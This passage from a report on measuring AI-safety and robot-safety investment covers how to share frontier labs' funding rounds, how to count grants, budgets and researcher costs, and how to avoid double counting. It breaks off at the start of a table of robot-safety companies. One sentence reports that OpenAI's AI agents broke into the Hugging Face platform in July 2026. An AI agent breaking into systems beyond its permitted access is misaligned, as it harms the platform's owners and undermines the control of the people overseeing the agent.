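The distinction between a 0 and a blank is also worth copying. Development Initiatives calculates that climate finance from donors' aid budgets rose from $4.5 billion in 2009 to $22.4 billion in 2022, counting 40% of significant projects. But donors had left $37.4 billion of aid unscored in 2009 and only $4.0 billion in 2021, so some of the increase must come from checking more projects. Likewise, if an analyst measuring AI safety investment examines 50 companies one year and 200 the next, the total will probably rise even if nobody spends more on safety.

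A project can have more than one marker, so the OECD subtracts the overlap when it calculates totals across markers. An analyst has to do the same when combining overlapping lists of safety companies.

Some donors avoid fixed percentages by estimating a share for each project. Britain assesses the parts of each programme separately, and a similar calculation for Sorrel gives the correct $15 million. This takes much more work, and officials often lack the detail they need. According to Development Initiatives, a contract with three objectives, one of them about climate, may then count as 33% climate-related. This shortcut can produce large errors. If Sorrel's budget listed three other items alongside its three safety items, an analyst who knew only the number of items would put the safety share at 50%.

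### Extra cost

Eurostat values "cleaner" products by how much more they cost than an ordinary equivalent. These products have another main purpose but do less environmental damage than the usual version. De la Fuente and Pizarro give the example of an electric car, which people buy mainly for transport. If it costs $40,000 and a comparable petrol car costs $34,000, the environmental spending is $6,000.

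Sorrel's extra cost depends on which company it is compared with. Compared with an identical company that does no safety work, the extra cost is $15 million. But no hospital would buy from such a company. Suppose the least careful competitor that can still find customers spends $6 million on safety. Compared with that competitor, Sorrel's extra cost is $9 million, because it would have had to spend the first $6 million anyway to sell its product.

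This makes the extra-cost rule good at separating voluntary safety work from ordinary business costs, but poor at tracking total safety spending over time. If every competitor started to spend $15 million, Sorrel's extra cost would fall to zero even though the industry was doing more safety work.

Some spending can't be divided. De la Fuente and Pizarro give the example of a commercial forest that also absorbs carbon. They recommend identifying the whole cost as having a second purpose, because every tree serves both purposes and no part of the cost is extra spending for carbon absorption. Training a model with human feedback is often similar. An analyst can report such spending separately, as serving both purposes, but can't derive a safety share from it.

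### What the rules do to a $65 billion round

The choice of rule matters most for developers of frontier models. PitchBook's *Global Unicorn Tracker* (Granda, Rolfes and Wilkins, 2026) reports that Anthropic's $65 billion round made up 44.9% of all the money unicorns raised in the second quarter of 2026 and was 5.4 times the size of the next-largest round.

Each percentage point of that round assigned to safety is $650 million, slightly more than the $643 million that all the companies in New Market Pitch's safety and governance counts raised in early 2026. Without the $15 billion that investors had committed earlier, a point is $500 million, which is still more than the safety count alone.

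Under the primary-purpose rule, Anthropic's $65 billion round counts as either nothing or the full amount. If safety is scored as "significant", $26 billion counts at the EU's 40%, and between $19.5 billion and $32.5 billion across the usual range of 30% to 50%. The extra-cost rule requires a comparable company that does only the minimum of safety work. It is hard to name one, because the other leading developers also have safety teams and their models differ from Anthropic's in many other ways.

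PitchBook's classification doesn't help an analyst choose a safety share. In his 2024 overview, Burke listed OpenAI and Anthropic under "AI core", though the same report had a separate subsegment for foundation models. By the end of 2023, OpenAI had raised $10.3 billion and Anthropic $7.3 billion. An analyst who relied on that label would have given all $17.6 billion a safety share of 0. But the label describes the companies' place in the market, so it isn't evidence that they did no safety work.

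### Evidence for a safety share

A better estimate has to start from how a company spends its money. For a frontier developer, most of the cost is staff and computing. If those were the only costs, the safety share would be

s = f × a + (1 − f) × b

where f is the fraction of spending that goes on staff, a is the safety fraction of staff costs, and b is the safety fraction of computing.

Suppose a company spends 20% of its money on staff and 80% on computing, and safety accounts for 10% of the staff spending and 2% of the computing spending. Safety's share of total spending is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.02, or 3.6%. If safety accounts for 20% of the computing spending instead, its share rises to 18%. For a $65 billion round, those shares are $2.3 billion and $11.7 billion. An analyst who counted only staff would report 10%, or $6.5 billion, in both cases.

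Safety staff are the easiest part of a company's safety work to count from outside, because job titles and author lists are often public. A headcount includes people whose main job is safety, but leaves out the computing they use and the engineers elsewhere who spend part of their time on safety. It also depends on which teams count as safety. People who remove spam accounts and people who study whether a model might deceive its developers may both work in "safety", but only the second group does frontier safety research.

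Staff numbers can also change quickly. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that the company's staff working on the long-term risks of very capable AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. OpenAI had roughly a thousand employees at the start of that year, so even 30 people were about 3% of its staff. The share working on safety of any kind was at least that high, because Kokotajlo did not count people who worked on more ordinary risks.

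**Computing.** OpenAI's best-known safety commitment suggests a much higher share, but the company's computing was growing fast and the promise covered only what it had secured by July 2023. That month it set up a "Superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems far more capable than people, and promised the team 20% of the computing power secured so far, for use over four years. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by then and went on to use 1,000 over the four years, the promised 20 units would be only 2% of the total.

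The team lasted less than a year. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company moved the remaining researchers into other groups. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received anything close to the promised 20% and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests. The pledge is therefore evidence of what OpenAI promised in 2023, but an analyst shouldn't use 20% as the safety share of any OpenAI round.

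Actual computing use would be the best single measure, because computing is such a large part of the cost. Granda and colleagues point out that the companies building frontier models depend on rented computing power. Burke describes deals in which large technology companies invest in AI developers and commit the money to future cloud purchases, so it can go almost straight back to the investor as payment for computing. But developers rarely publish how they divide their computing between teams, and even with an internal record, some work would be hard to classify. Examples include training with human feedback and the software that screens customers' requests for dangerous content, which uses computing every time someone sends a message.

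Counting a company's papers is a poor guide to its spending, because developers have commercial reasons to keep work on capabilities secret and fewer reasons to hide work on safety. A laboratory could publish thirty safety papers and ten others, and still spend 95% of its budget on training larger models. Papers also vary greatly in cost, from one researcher working with a small model to weeks of experiments on the company's largest. A company's papers are more useful for checking whether it does any safety research, and what kind, than for deciding how much money to count as safety investment.

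Company accounts could in principle show how much of a funding round went to safety work, but private companies seldom publish detailed ones. A company that sells shares to the public in the United States has to publish a prospectus with audited accounts. On 1 June Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted to the US Securities and Exchange Commission a draft registration statement for a proposed share sale. The announcement gave no spending figures.

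Even a full prospectus may not contain a figure for safety. American accounting rules require a company to report its total spending on research and development but not to break it down by purpose. A company must also say what it will do with the money it raises, but companies often say only "general corporate purposes". Any figure for safety is therefore voluntary, and an analyst who finds one should check whether it includes computing and which teams it covers. If the accounts give only total research spending, that total is an upper limit on spending on safety research, and probably far above the actual amount.

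The safety share of a company's budget may differ from the safety share of its funding round. Anthropic's sales were running at $47 billion a year by June 2026, according to the website Your AI Reference (2026), so investors are far from its only source of money. If safety takes 4% of a company's whole budget, applying 4% to the round assumes that investors' money pays for the same mix of work as customers' money. If sales already cover the existing staff and the new money goes mostly to new data centres, the safety share of the round is lower than 4%.

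### Whether a frontier developer counts in full

Some developers would object to splitting the round, because they build frontier models in order to make AI safe. Anthropic's March 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety* argues that the most serious problems may appear only in very capable systems, so researchers who work only with small models may never see them. It adds that some safety methods, such as using one AI system to supervise another, need a capable model to work, and that a company at the frontier has more influence over how governments and competitors behave. On this view, the cost of training a frontier model is part of the cost of safety research.

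The OECD's test for a "principal" score is about the objective of whoever provides the funding, so it doesn't support counting such a company in full just because its founders might never have started it without their concern about safety. Anthropic's investors valued it at $965 billion, and it is very unlikely that most of them would have refused to invest in an equally profitable company with no interest in safety. Some may have seen safety as a commercial advantage. Burke listed Anthropic's "focus on baked-in safety" among the reasons it could stand out with business customers.

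Critics of the frontier developers reply that most of the money buys capability. Burke's own definition of foundation model companies mentions their substantial computing costs in competing on academic benchmarks, but not safety. Customers then pay for what the models can do. Some critics go further and argue that a safety-minded developer speeds up competition between laboratories, so its spending on capability makes the world less safe. If they are right, counting the whole round as safety investment would overstate the total and include a lot of money that makes the world less safe.

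The company's argument justifies counting some of the cost of frontier models, but not all of it. Unlike astronomers, who are the main users of a telescope, safety researchers are a small minority of a commercial model's users. Accountants usually divide a shared cost by use. If a model costs $1 billion to train and the safety team accounts for 3% of the computing that later runs on it, the team's share of the training cost is $30 million. A company might fairly object that its safety team would need the whole model even if nobody else used it. In that case, the relevant figure is what the team would pay for similar access elsewhere. Outside researchers can rent access to some models and download others, usually for far less than the cost of training one, though they may not get the same access to a leading model's internal workings.

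Counting developers' rounds in full would also make it hard to decide which developers to exclude. If Anthropic qualifies because of its stated purpose, OpenAI seems to qualify too. OpenAI says its mission is to make sure that highly capable AI benefits all of humanity, and Granda and colleagues note that a nonprofit foundation still controls it. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, according to Your AI Reference. The two companies' rounds total $187 billion, about half of the AI venture money that PitchBook counted for American companies in the first half of the year. A safety total that included both in full would mostly measure investment in frontier models.

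The analyst should estimate a frontier developer's safety share from its spending, and give a range where the evidence is thin. The full round can still appear on a separate line, as money raised by companies that say safety is their purpose, so that readers who accept that claim can count it.

### Testing a name against disclosed work

There is a stronger case for counting all of Safe Superintelligence's funding as safety investment than all of Anthropic's or OpenAI's, because Safe Superintelligence has no product that competes with its work on safety. If the company is judged by its name and stated intention, the full $5 billion that Nvidia invested in July 2026 counts.

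Safe Superintelligence can't be classified by technical nature, Eurostat's preferred test, because its research is secret. The Rio handbook also gives a mixed result. A title and description that point clearly to the objective make a "principal" score more likely, and the company easily meets that condition. But for an aid project to count as helping people adapt to climate change, for example, its documents must also contain specific measures. The equivalent for the company would be a description of its safety methods or tests, which it hasn't published.

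The usual evidence about spending is no more helpful. A headcount would put the safety share at 100% whatever employees actually do, because safety is the company's stated purpose and everyone there could reasonably be called safety staff. The company has published too little research to show how it divides its effort, and it is private and has no public accounts. The extra computing power from the Nvidia deal doesn't settle the question either, since the company could use it to study how to control a powerful system, to build one, or both.

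The most accurate score for Safe Superintelligence is therefore a blank. A 0 would mean that someone had examined its work and found no significant safety aim, which is almost certainly wrong. A 1 would treat the company's self-description as proof. A table of safety investment should list the $5 billion on its own line as "not assessed", outside the main total, with a note that each percentage point counted as safety would add $50 million to that total. A published figure for how the company divides its computing between safety and capability would be enough to start an estimate.

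## Counting grants, public budgets and research staff

Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory that studies how to keep AI systems under human control, received a $36 million grant in November 2025, according to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. The grant falls outside the scope of a venture database because nonprofits, like universities and government institutes, don't sell shares. Much frontier safety research happens in these three kinds of organisation, so analysts who want to include it have to count grants and public budgets, and estimate the rest from the number of researchers.

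### The forum survey and its figures for 2023

The best-known public estimate is *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*. It mainly counts grants from the databases that large funders publish, and adds rough estimates for everyone else. Most of the detailed figures are for around 2023.

| Source of money | Estimate ($ million) | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open Philanthropy | 46 | Grant database |
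| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 30 | Published grants |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 4.3 | About two-thirds of all its grants |
| Safety teams at four AI companies | 32 | Staff numbers and salaries |
| Universities | 11 | A guess, plus one US government programme |
| Frontier Model Forum (an industry group) | 10 | Announcement |
| OpenAI's grants to outside researchers | 10 | Announcement |
| Individual donors | at least 2 | Guess |

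The rows add up to about $145 million, of which only $80 million comes from grant records. For earlier years, the survey cites other people's estimates of $9 million in 2017, about $40 million in 2019, and between $10 million and $50 million in 2020. The estimates are useful as history, but they cover different sets of funders, so they don't reliably show how funding changed from year to year.

The survey estimates company spending by multiplying guesses at the size of the safety teams at DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture (25 to 95 people in all) by a cost per person. A simulation gives $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. Adding up the four companies' separate ranges gives a wider one, from $12 million to $73 million. The simulated range is narrower because four independent guesses are unlikely to all be too low or all too high. But the guesses share a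 method, and if it allows too little for computing, as the survey suggests, all four are too low.

The university estimate is much weaker. It ranges from $220,000 to $64 million, depending on whether it includes academics outside the effective altruism movement, whose donors funded much of the early work on AI safety. The survey uses $1 million, on the view that Open Philanthropy and similar funders already pay for most academic safety groups. It then adds $10 million for 2023 from a US National Science Foundation (NSF) programme. Open Philanthropy supplied $5 million of that programme's $20 million, so the total counts some of the money twice if Open Philanthropy's own database also lists the gift.

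Single large gifts also distort the yearly totals. Open Philanthropy's $11 million for a Berkeley research centre was meant to last five years, but all of it counts towards 2021. The survey leaves out a $665 million cryptocurrency donation to the Future of Life Institute that year, which would have dominated the total. For 2022 it includes $32 million from the FTX Future Fund, whose parent company went bankrupt that November, and warns that some of those grants may never have reached the recipients.

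### Grants in 2025 and 2026

The closest thing to an update is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last revised on 1 November. Manifund runs a platform where donors fund safety projects. The bulletin's figures, in millions of dollars, are partly guesses based on public information.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | 409 | 1,000 |
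| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | – | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| Four smaller funders | 7 | 33 |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 |

The grant total for 2025 is only slightly below the $626 million that New Market Pitch counted for AI safety startups, which excludes Safe Superintelligence. Much of the venture money went to AI assurance and security, while the grants are mostly for frontier risks, though they also cover training courses, policy work and events. Goodfire raised $50 million in 2025, less than a tenth of the grant total, so a venture count can easily miss most of the money for frontier research.

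The 2026 figures are less reliable. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's $64 million is close to what its main round has already recommended. But Longview's $200 million comes from a hiring page that is no longer online, and Macroscopic's $100 million is a maximum for all its interests, including animal welfare. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is Manifund's estimate, and the foundation had not published a list of the grants by November. Those grants are part of an "AI resilience" programme that also covers biological threats and AI's effects on young people. Halving the Longview, Macroscopic and OpenAI Foundation figures would lower the total to about $1.58 billion.

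Foundations also fund AI work that has nothing to do with safety. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announces $50 million for 163 nonprofits to explore how AI can help with areas such as community services, the arts and local journalism. The safety share of this money is zero or close to it.

Coefficient Giving, funded mostly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, made up 72% of the 2025 total, so its figure deserves the most checking. At least three figures are available for 2025. The foundation's public database shows $324 million for its main AI fund. Manifund adds $85 million from a second fund, for global catastrophic risks, to get $409 million. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports $351 million for technical safety, security and building up the field.

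The foundation's own series is the best one for comparing years, with $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and more than $1 billion expected in 2026. The foundation committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. Adding the survey's $46 million for 2023 to the start of this series would be a mistake, because some of the increase to $168 million probably comes from a wider definition and better records.

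Grant databases are also incomplete. A reader's comment on *Historical EA funding data* (2025) suggests that Open Philanthropy's database may have been missing up to half of the foundation's 2025 spending on catastrophic risks. Manifund found that the database still lacked the foundation's largest AI safety grant, $160 million for a new alignment organisation called Resolution, more than three months after the announcement. The recorded 2025 total for the catastrophic risk fund also fell from $97 million to $85 million in two weeks, apparently because the foundation had changed the dates or categories of some grants.

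Some foundations have no category for AI safety either. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* page lists two grants totaling $450,000 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists. The foundation filed the 2025 grant under "Special Initiatives" and the 2026 grant under democracy, rights and governance. An analyst could find both grants only by reading the descriptions or already knowing the recipient.

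Manifund's Trace database combines many funders' lists of grants. According to *Announcing Trace*, it held $2.8 billion of AI safety funding when it opened in August 2026, in over 4,500 grants going back to 2003. By November the total was $3.5 billion. The increase includes an unknown mix of new grants and old ones that Manifund had only just found, so comparing two downloads doesn't measure how much funders gave in between. Trace also includes rough estimates, marked as such, and animal welfare grants that came with the lists it copied. It itemises only 9% of the $47 million it records for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund.

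*We're building grantmaking.ai* describes a public database of organisations that need money, which it calls "Crunchbase meets GiveWell for AI safety". The database could help an analyst find new nonprofits before they appear in any funder's list.

### Public budgets

In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce that later became the AI Security Institute. The announcement is a poor guide to the institute's annual spending, so an analyst needs its budget or accounts. A budget can overstate the work done if posts stay empty. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith that government AI institutes have found it hard to keep staff.

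Government bodies sometimes distribute private money. The AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is a pooled fund of over £27 million, and Manifund lists Schmidt Sciences, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft among its backers. Counting all £27 million as government spending overstates the government's share, and adding it to the foundations' totals counts their contributions twice. Nobody has published how much each backer contributed, so it is better to list the fund separately for now.

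US public funding for AI safety is spread over several agencies. One current programme, AI Forge, from NSF and the defence research agency DARPA, funds university research on interpretability, control, robustness and assurance. Each award is about $1.5 million for one year, so ten awards would total about $15 million and forty would total about $60 million.

Only the share of a general research budget that goes to safety should be counted, as with mixed funding rounds. In 2022 Britain's main research funder announced £117 million (about $150 million) for doctoral training in AI. Responsible and trustworthy AI was one of its subjects, alongside health, agriculture and defence. Counting the full amount as safety spending would add more than the table's $145 million total for 2023. If a tenth of the students work on safety and each takes four years, public spending on safety from this programme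 is about £2.9 million a year.

### How future giving depends on AI companies' shares

Redwood was one of two outside groups that OpenAI brought in after its AI agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Stan (2026) points out in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on what those companies are worth, because the next wave of donors will be people who own their shares.

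Smith cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion of new charitable assets. If donors spent 10% of that a year, they would give $37 billion annually, which Berger rounds to about $40 billion. In *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, Olson (2026) expects the listings to create the world's largest charitable organisations.

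These sums are for all causes, and the share for AI safety is unknown. A 2% share would be $740 million a year, less than half of what Manifund expects for 2026, and a 10% share would be $3.7 billion. Anthropic has since listed its shares. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company has pledged 5% of its shares and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of theirs. None of this should be counted as safety funding until a donor or foundation commits a specific amount to safety work.

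The money could also fail to arrive. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One of the people he consulted would have guessed more than 10%. Chen, who founded Manifund, suspects that existing funders such as Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, are also heavily invested in AI. If so, grants and venture investment will tend to rise and fall together, and a fall in both may reflect lower share prices more than reduced interest in safety.

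### Estimating cost from the number of researchers

Where there is no grant or budget to count, an analyst can estimate spending from staff:

C = N × w × k

N is the number of researchers, w is their average salary, and k is the ratio of an organisation's total costs to its salaries. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* takes k from the tax returns of two nonprofits, with 1.6 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and 3.3 for Redwood. Payroll taxes, health insurance and pensions typically add about 30% to a salary, and the other non-salary costs include offices, travel and computing. The survey uses 2 as a rule of thumb, but not consistently. It puts Anthropic's median salary at $360,000 and its cost per employee at $600,000, whereas doubling the salary would give $720,000.

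The survey found over 200 people who list "AI safety" as a research interest on their Google Scholar profiles. This headcount is at least two years old and surely higher now, but it shows how much the answer depends on the cost per person. The low salary in the table is what Schmidt Sciences offers research fellows for 2027, and the high salary is the survey's figure for Anthropic.

| | Low | High |
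| --- | --- | --- |
| Salary | $160,000 | $360,000 |
| Total cost ÷ salaries | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| Cost per researcher | $256,000 | $1,188,000 |
| Cost of 200 researchers | $51 million | $238 million |

Every 100 researchers add between $26 million and $119 million. The low figure might suit a university group working mainly on theory, and the high figure a laboratory running many experiments on large models. Using separate costs for each kind of organisation would therefore narrow the range considerably.

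Who counts as a safety researcher is just as uncertain. People choose their own Google Scholar labels, and a count based on them misses engineers who don't publish. It also includes people at companies and nonprofits, whose cost may already be in another part of the total. A professor with one safety project out of five should count as 0.2 of a researcher. The 13 funders in Manifund's bulletin have the equivalent of about 140 full-time staff working on AI safety. These staff support research but don't do it, so an analyst can reasonably leave them out as long as the analyst says so.

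The formula can greatly overstate the cost of people new to the field. By November 2026 the training organisation BlueDot Impact had made 95 grants to people moving into AI safety or biosecurity, totalling $5.65 million, or about $59,000 each. Counting each grant as a full researcher at the low cost would give $24 million, more than four times what BlueDot paid.

Computing is probably the main reason k was twice as high at Redwood as at MIRI, whose research was largely mathematical. Both ratios may now be too low, because Coefficient Giving encourages the organisations it funds to ask for larger computing budgets and higher salaries. For safety teams inside frontier companies, computing can exceed all other spending and needs a separate estimate. The foundation's staff recently recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years, or about $35 million a year, which would pay for roughly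 137 researchers at the low cost per researcher or 29 at the high one. To check these figures, Redwood's yearly budget could be divided by the number of researchers it actually employs, which would give a much more current cost per person than the old tax returns.

### Combining grants, spending and venture money

Adding the estimated cost of Redwood's researchers to the grant that pays them would count the same money twice, just as adding Fennel's funding to its spending would. The staff method should therefore be used only for work that no grant, budget or funding round already covers, or to produce a separate total for spending.

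The amounts promised, paid and spent can also differ widely. Manifund cites a report that by late September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation had approved over $750 million in grant agreements across all its programmes, but had paid out nearly $200 million. Approvals and payments are both fair measures of the foundation's giving, but an analyst has to use the same measure for every funder.

A spending total should spread multi-year grants over the years they cover. Coefficient Giving's staff recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. With Redwood's $70 million, that makes $138 million in commitments in 2026 but only about $58 million a year in spending. A new grant may also replace an old one, which is worth checking before adding them. If Redwood's $70 million includes some of the $36 million from November 2025, adding the two overstates its funding.

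Regrants, which are grants that one funder makes with another's money, should count once. Manifund moved $7.05 million in the first ten months of 2026, but $2.77 million of that came from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which has its own row in the table. Manifund also gives individual experts budgets to distribute, and its *Where regrantors give* shows $5.1 million passing through them in 331 grants. If a foundation supplied the money, its total may include the same grants. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that over $200 million of the money it directed that year came from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, so those donors' own totals may include the same money. A shared donor doesn't prove that two totals overlap. Moskovitz is also giving $29 million through the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2026, which should be removed only if Coefficient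 Giving's total includes it.

The same problem arises when recipients publish totals. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announces commitments to a safety nonprofit from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, among others. All three are already in the funders' table. Such announcements are useful for finding grants missing from the databases, but the amounts shouldn't be added to the table's total.

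When a foundation buys shares in a safety company, the purchase is an investment, even if the foundation lists it with its grants. Open Philanthropy's database included "grants and impact investments" together, and a venture database may record the same purchase as part of a funding round. What happens to the shares afterwards doesn't change the amount invested. The Against Malaria Foundation announced in *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) that it will receive shares from such deals. If Coefficient Giving pays $20 million for shares in a safety company and gives them to the charity, $20 million has gone into AI safety and the gift adds nothing. This could soon matter a great deal, because Coefficient Giving expects such investments to reach hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027.

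Gifts of computing are best kept on a separate line, because researchers can't pay salaries with them. Nvidia has committed computing that it values at $250 million, over five years, to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. That is $50 million a year, though providing it probably costs Nvidia less. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for its own model-training service.

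This invented example combines these rules. A foundation reports $100 million of safety funding for the year: $60 million for a three-year grant, $15 million for one-year grants, $10 million for a regranting fund and $15 million for shares in a startup. The regranting fund gives away $12 million, including the foundation's $10 million. Safety startups raise $80 million, including the foundation's $15 million, and spend $25 million. Safety teams at large companies cost $40 million. The table shows all figures in millions of dollars.

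| | Adding everything | Money provided | Spending in the year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Foundation | 100 | 75 | 35 |
| Regranting fund | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Startups' funding rounds | 80 | 80 | – |
| Startups' spending | 25 | – | 25 |
| Teams at large companies | 40 | – | 40 |
| Total | 257 | 167 | 112 |

The foundation's $75 million in the second column excludes the regranted money and the shares, which are in the two rows below it. Its $35 million in the third column is the one-year grants plus a third of the three-year grant. Counting grants from earlier years that were still running would raise the spending total. The company teams appear only under spending because no outside funder paid for them specifically. An analyst should use the $167 million to compare grants with venture investment and the $112 million to estimate how much safety work took place.

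## Measuring safety investment in robotics and self-driving vehicles

PitchBook publishes investment totals for AI and robotics, but neither total has a separate category for physical safety. In *Robotics & Physical AI VC Trends*, Javaheri (2026) counts $27.7 billion of venture investment in robotics worldwide in 2025, across 1,009 deals, about twice the $13.7 billion invested in 2024. He divides the investment into eight segments.

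| Segment | Deal value ($ billion) | Deals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defence and security | 8.0 | 234 |
| Industrial | 5.9 | 201 |
| Consumer | 5.3 | 94 |
| Software and AI | 3.4 | 124 |
| Medical and healthcare | 1.9 | 83 |
| Hardware and components | 1.5 | 134 |
| Logistics and warehousing | 1.2 | 81 |
| Agriculture and food | about 0.5 | about 60 |

(The last row comes from subtracting the others from the total.)

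PitchBook puts self-driving cars in the "autonomous machines" segment of its AI vertical, not in any of the robotics segments. "Autonomous machines" also includes intelligent robots, so adding it to the robotics total would count many robot makers twice.

The 2025 figures are already a poor guide to 2026. PitchBook's *Robotics & Physical AI* page has since listed reports on the first and second quarters, under June and September. For the third quarter, Institutional Investor's *Hedge Funds Embrace Robotics* gives Crunchbase's worldwide figure of $9.9 billion, up 130% from $4.3 billion a year earlier. PitchBook's figure for the earlier quarter was $5.9 billion, so comparing Crunchbase's new figure with PitchBook's old one would show growth of only 68%.

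### Searching for "safety" in robotics

Physical safety, as defined earlier, concerns injury or damage that a machine could cause. In robotics, however, a search for words like "safety" and "hazard" mostly returns companies whose robots protect people from other dangers.

The largest false match is the category "hazardous-environment robots", whose companies raised $681 million in 60 deals in 2025. These robots work in places such as mines, power plants and heavy industry so that people don't have to. A robot that inspects a gas leak keeps a worker away from the gas, but it is no less likely than any other robot to hit someone. One Chinese company, Juxie Intelligent, raised $281.4 million of the total.

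Individual companies cause the same problem. *Minerva Humanoids raises $10M for humanoids that do dangerous jobs* (Dina, 2026) describes a robot that lets specialists do bomb disposal and oil rig work from a distance. Energy Robotics (2025), which raised $13.5 million for software that runs inspection robots, advertises "worker safety" and says it has saved customers more than 32,000 hours of hazardous labour. SafeAI, despite its name, sells self-driving technology for mining and construction machines, and Torrijos and George list it alongside Caterpillar and Komatsu.

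Category names are no more reliable. In PitchBook's *Emerging Spaces*, "industrial workspace safety" means technology that prevents accidents at work and monitors staff health. Most of those accidents don't involve robots. "Govtech public safety" in the 209-category taxonomy means software for emergency calls, police and city permits. A search for "security" returns the whole $8 billion defence and security segment, $6.2 billion of which went to drone makers.

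These mistakes can easily outweigh the correct matches. Two specialist robot-safety companies described below raised a combined $24.9 million in 2025. Adding the $681 million from the hazardous-environment category would bring the total to $706 million, of which only 3.5% went to the robot-safety companies. Someone studying how robots affect workers' safety could fairly count the $681 million, but it doesn't measure how much investors spend on making robots safe.

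The same search also misses companies that should be counted. Torrijos and George describe the remote operation of robots as a "safety and orchestration layer", but they name the category only for teleoperation and fleet management. They also put simulation in the same category as the software that drives the vehicle, so a company that sells only simulated tests is grouped with Waymo. PitchBook's list of Emerging Spaces separates the two, so its "autonomous vehicle simulation" space is the better place to start.

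Other companies are missing because they describe their products in technical or commercial terms. Exein, a startup in Rome, raised $270 million in September 2026 for "security for physical AI", and PitchBook lists the story under cybersecurity on its news page. Companies that make sensors to detect people often call their product "perception". PitchBook would probably put them under sensors and vision systems, which is the largest part of the hardware segment and also includes cameras that check the quality of goods.

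In robotics, the most useful narrow search terms are safety standard numbers. A company that mentions ISO 13849, a standard for the safety-related controls of machines, is very likely to sell safety equipment or build machines that need it. An analyst should search for both "ISO 13849" and "ISO13849", and for phrases such as "safety-rated" and "emergency stop".

### What physical safety money pays for

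**Sensing and stopping.** The basic safety function of a robot near people is to notice a person and stop in time. Engineers work out how far away the person must be when the robot starts to react:

d = v × t + c

Here v is the speed at which the person approaches (usually taken as 1.6 metres per second), t is the time the sensor, controller and brakes need to stop the machine, and c is an allowance for things like an arm that reaches past the edge of the sensor's view. If the robot takes half a second to stop and the allowance is 0.2 metres, the distance is 1 metre. If it takes one second, the distance is 1.8 metres. A robot that is moving towards the person needs more distance. Better sensors and brakes therefore let people and robots work closer together, which is useful to customers for reasons besides safety.

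A safety-rated controller typically has two channels that check each other, and it stops the machine if they disagree, whereas an ordinary controller can fail without anyone noticing. ISO 13849 grades safety-rated systems from "a" to "e". At level "d", a dangerous failure should happen less than once in a million hours of operation. Sonair, which makes ultrasonic sensors for robots, is having its sensor certified to this level. Duplicate parts, self-tests and paperwork make safety-rated equipment more expensive than ordinary equipment that does the same job when nothing fails.

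**Simulation and testing.** SafeWorld sells software that simulates how a robot behaves around people, so testing puts no one at risk. A customer builds a scenario from a past incident, a safety standard or the robot's own logs, and the software runs thousands of variations with simulated people who react to the robot. The customer can repeat the tests after every software update. SafeWorld says physical tests are too slow and expensive to cover enough rare situations.

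A remote operator can take over from a control room when a robot gets stuck or does something dangerous. FORT Robotics, which makes safety controls for machines, bought the remote-supervision company Mapless AI in May 2026, and one of Mapless's founders described its product as a "core safety layer" for robots. But operators also keep robots working, and if nine in ten calls are about a robot that can't find a shelf, most of the operators' wages pay for uptime rather than safety.

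**Certification.** ISO 10218 sets safety requirements for industrial robots and the work areas around them, and ISO 26262 covers failures of the electronics in road vehicles. Meeting them takes engineers who list what could go wrong, tests that show each risk is under control, and often an outside assessor. Certification costs are easy to overstate when a company can't sell anything without approval, because ordinary development gets counted too. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Reliable Robotics hits a $1B valuation* (2026), Reliable Robotics is using money from a $275 million round to pay for the certification schedule for its self-flying aircraft. That work includes a great deal of ordinary development, because the company has to finish the autopilot before a regulator can approve it. The same article reports that the company raised $115 million in October, so the $275 million presumably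 includes earlier instalments.

### Specialist robot-safety companies

In this section, a funding round counts if a company announced it between August 2025 and early December 2026 and the company's main product prevents robots or vehicles from injuring people, or tests whether they will. At least six such rounds appear in news coverage.

| Company | Date | Product | Raised ($ million) |
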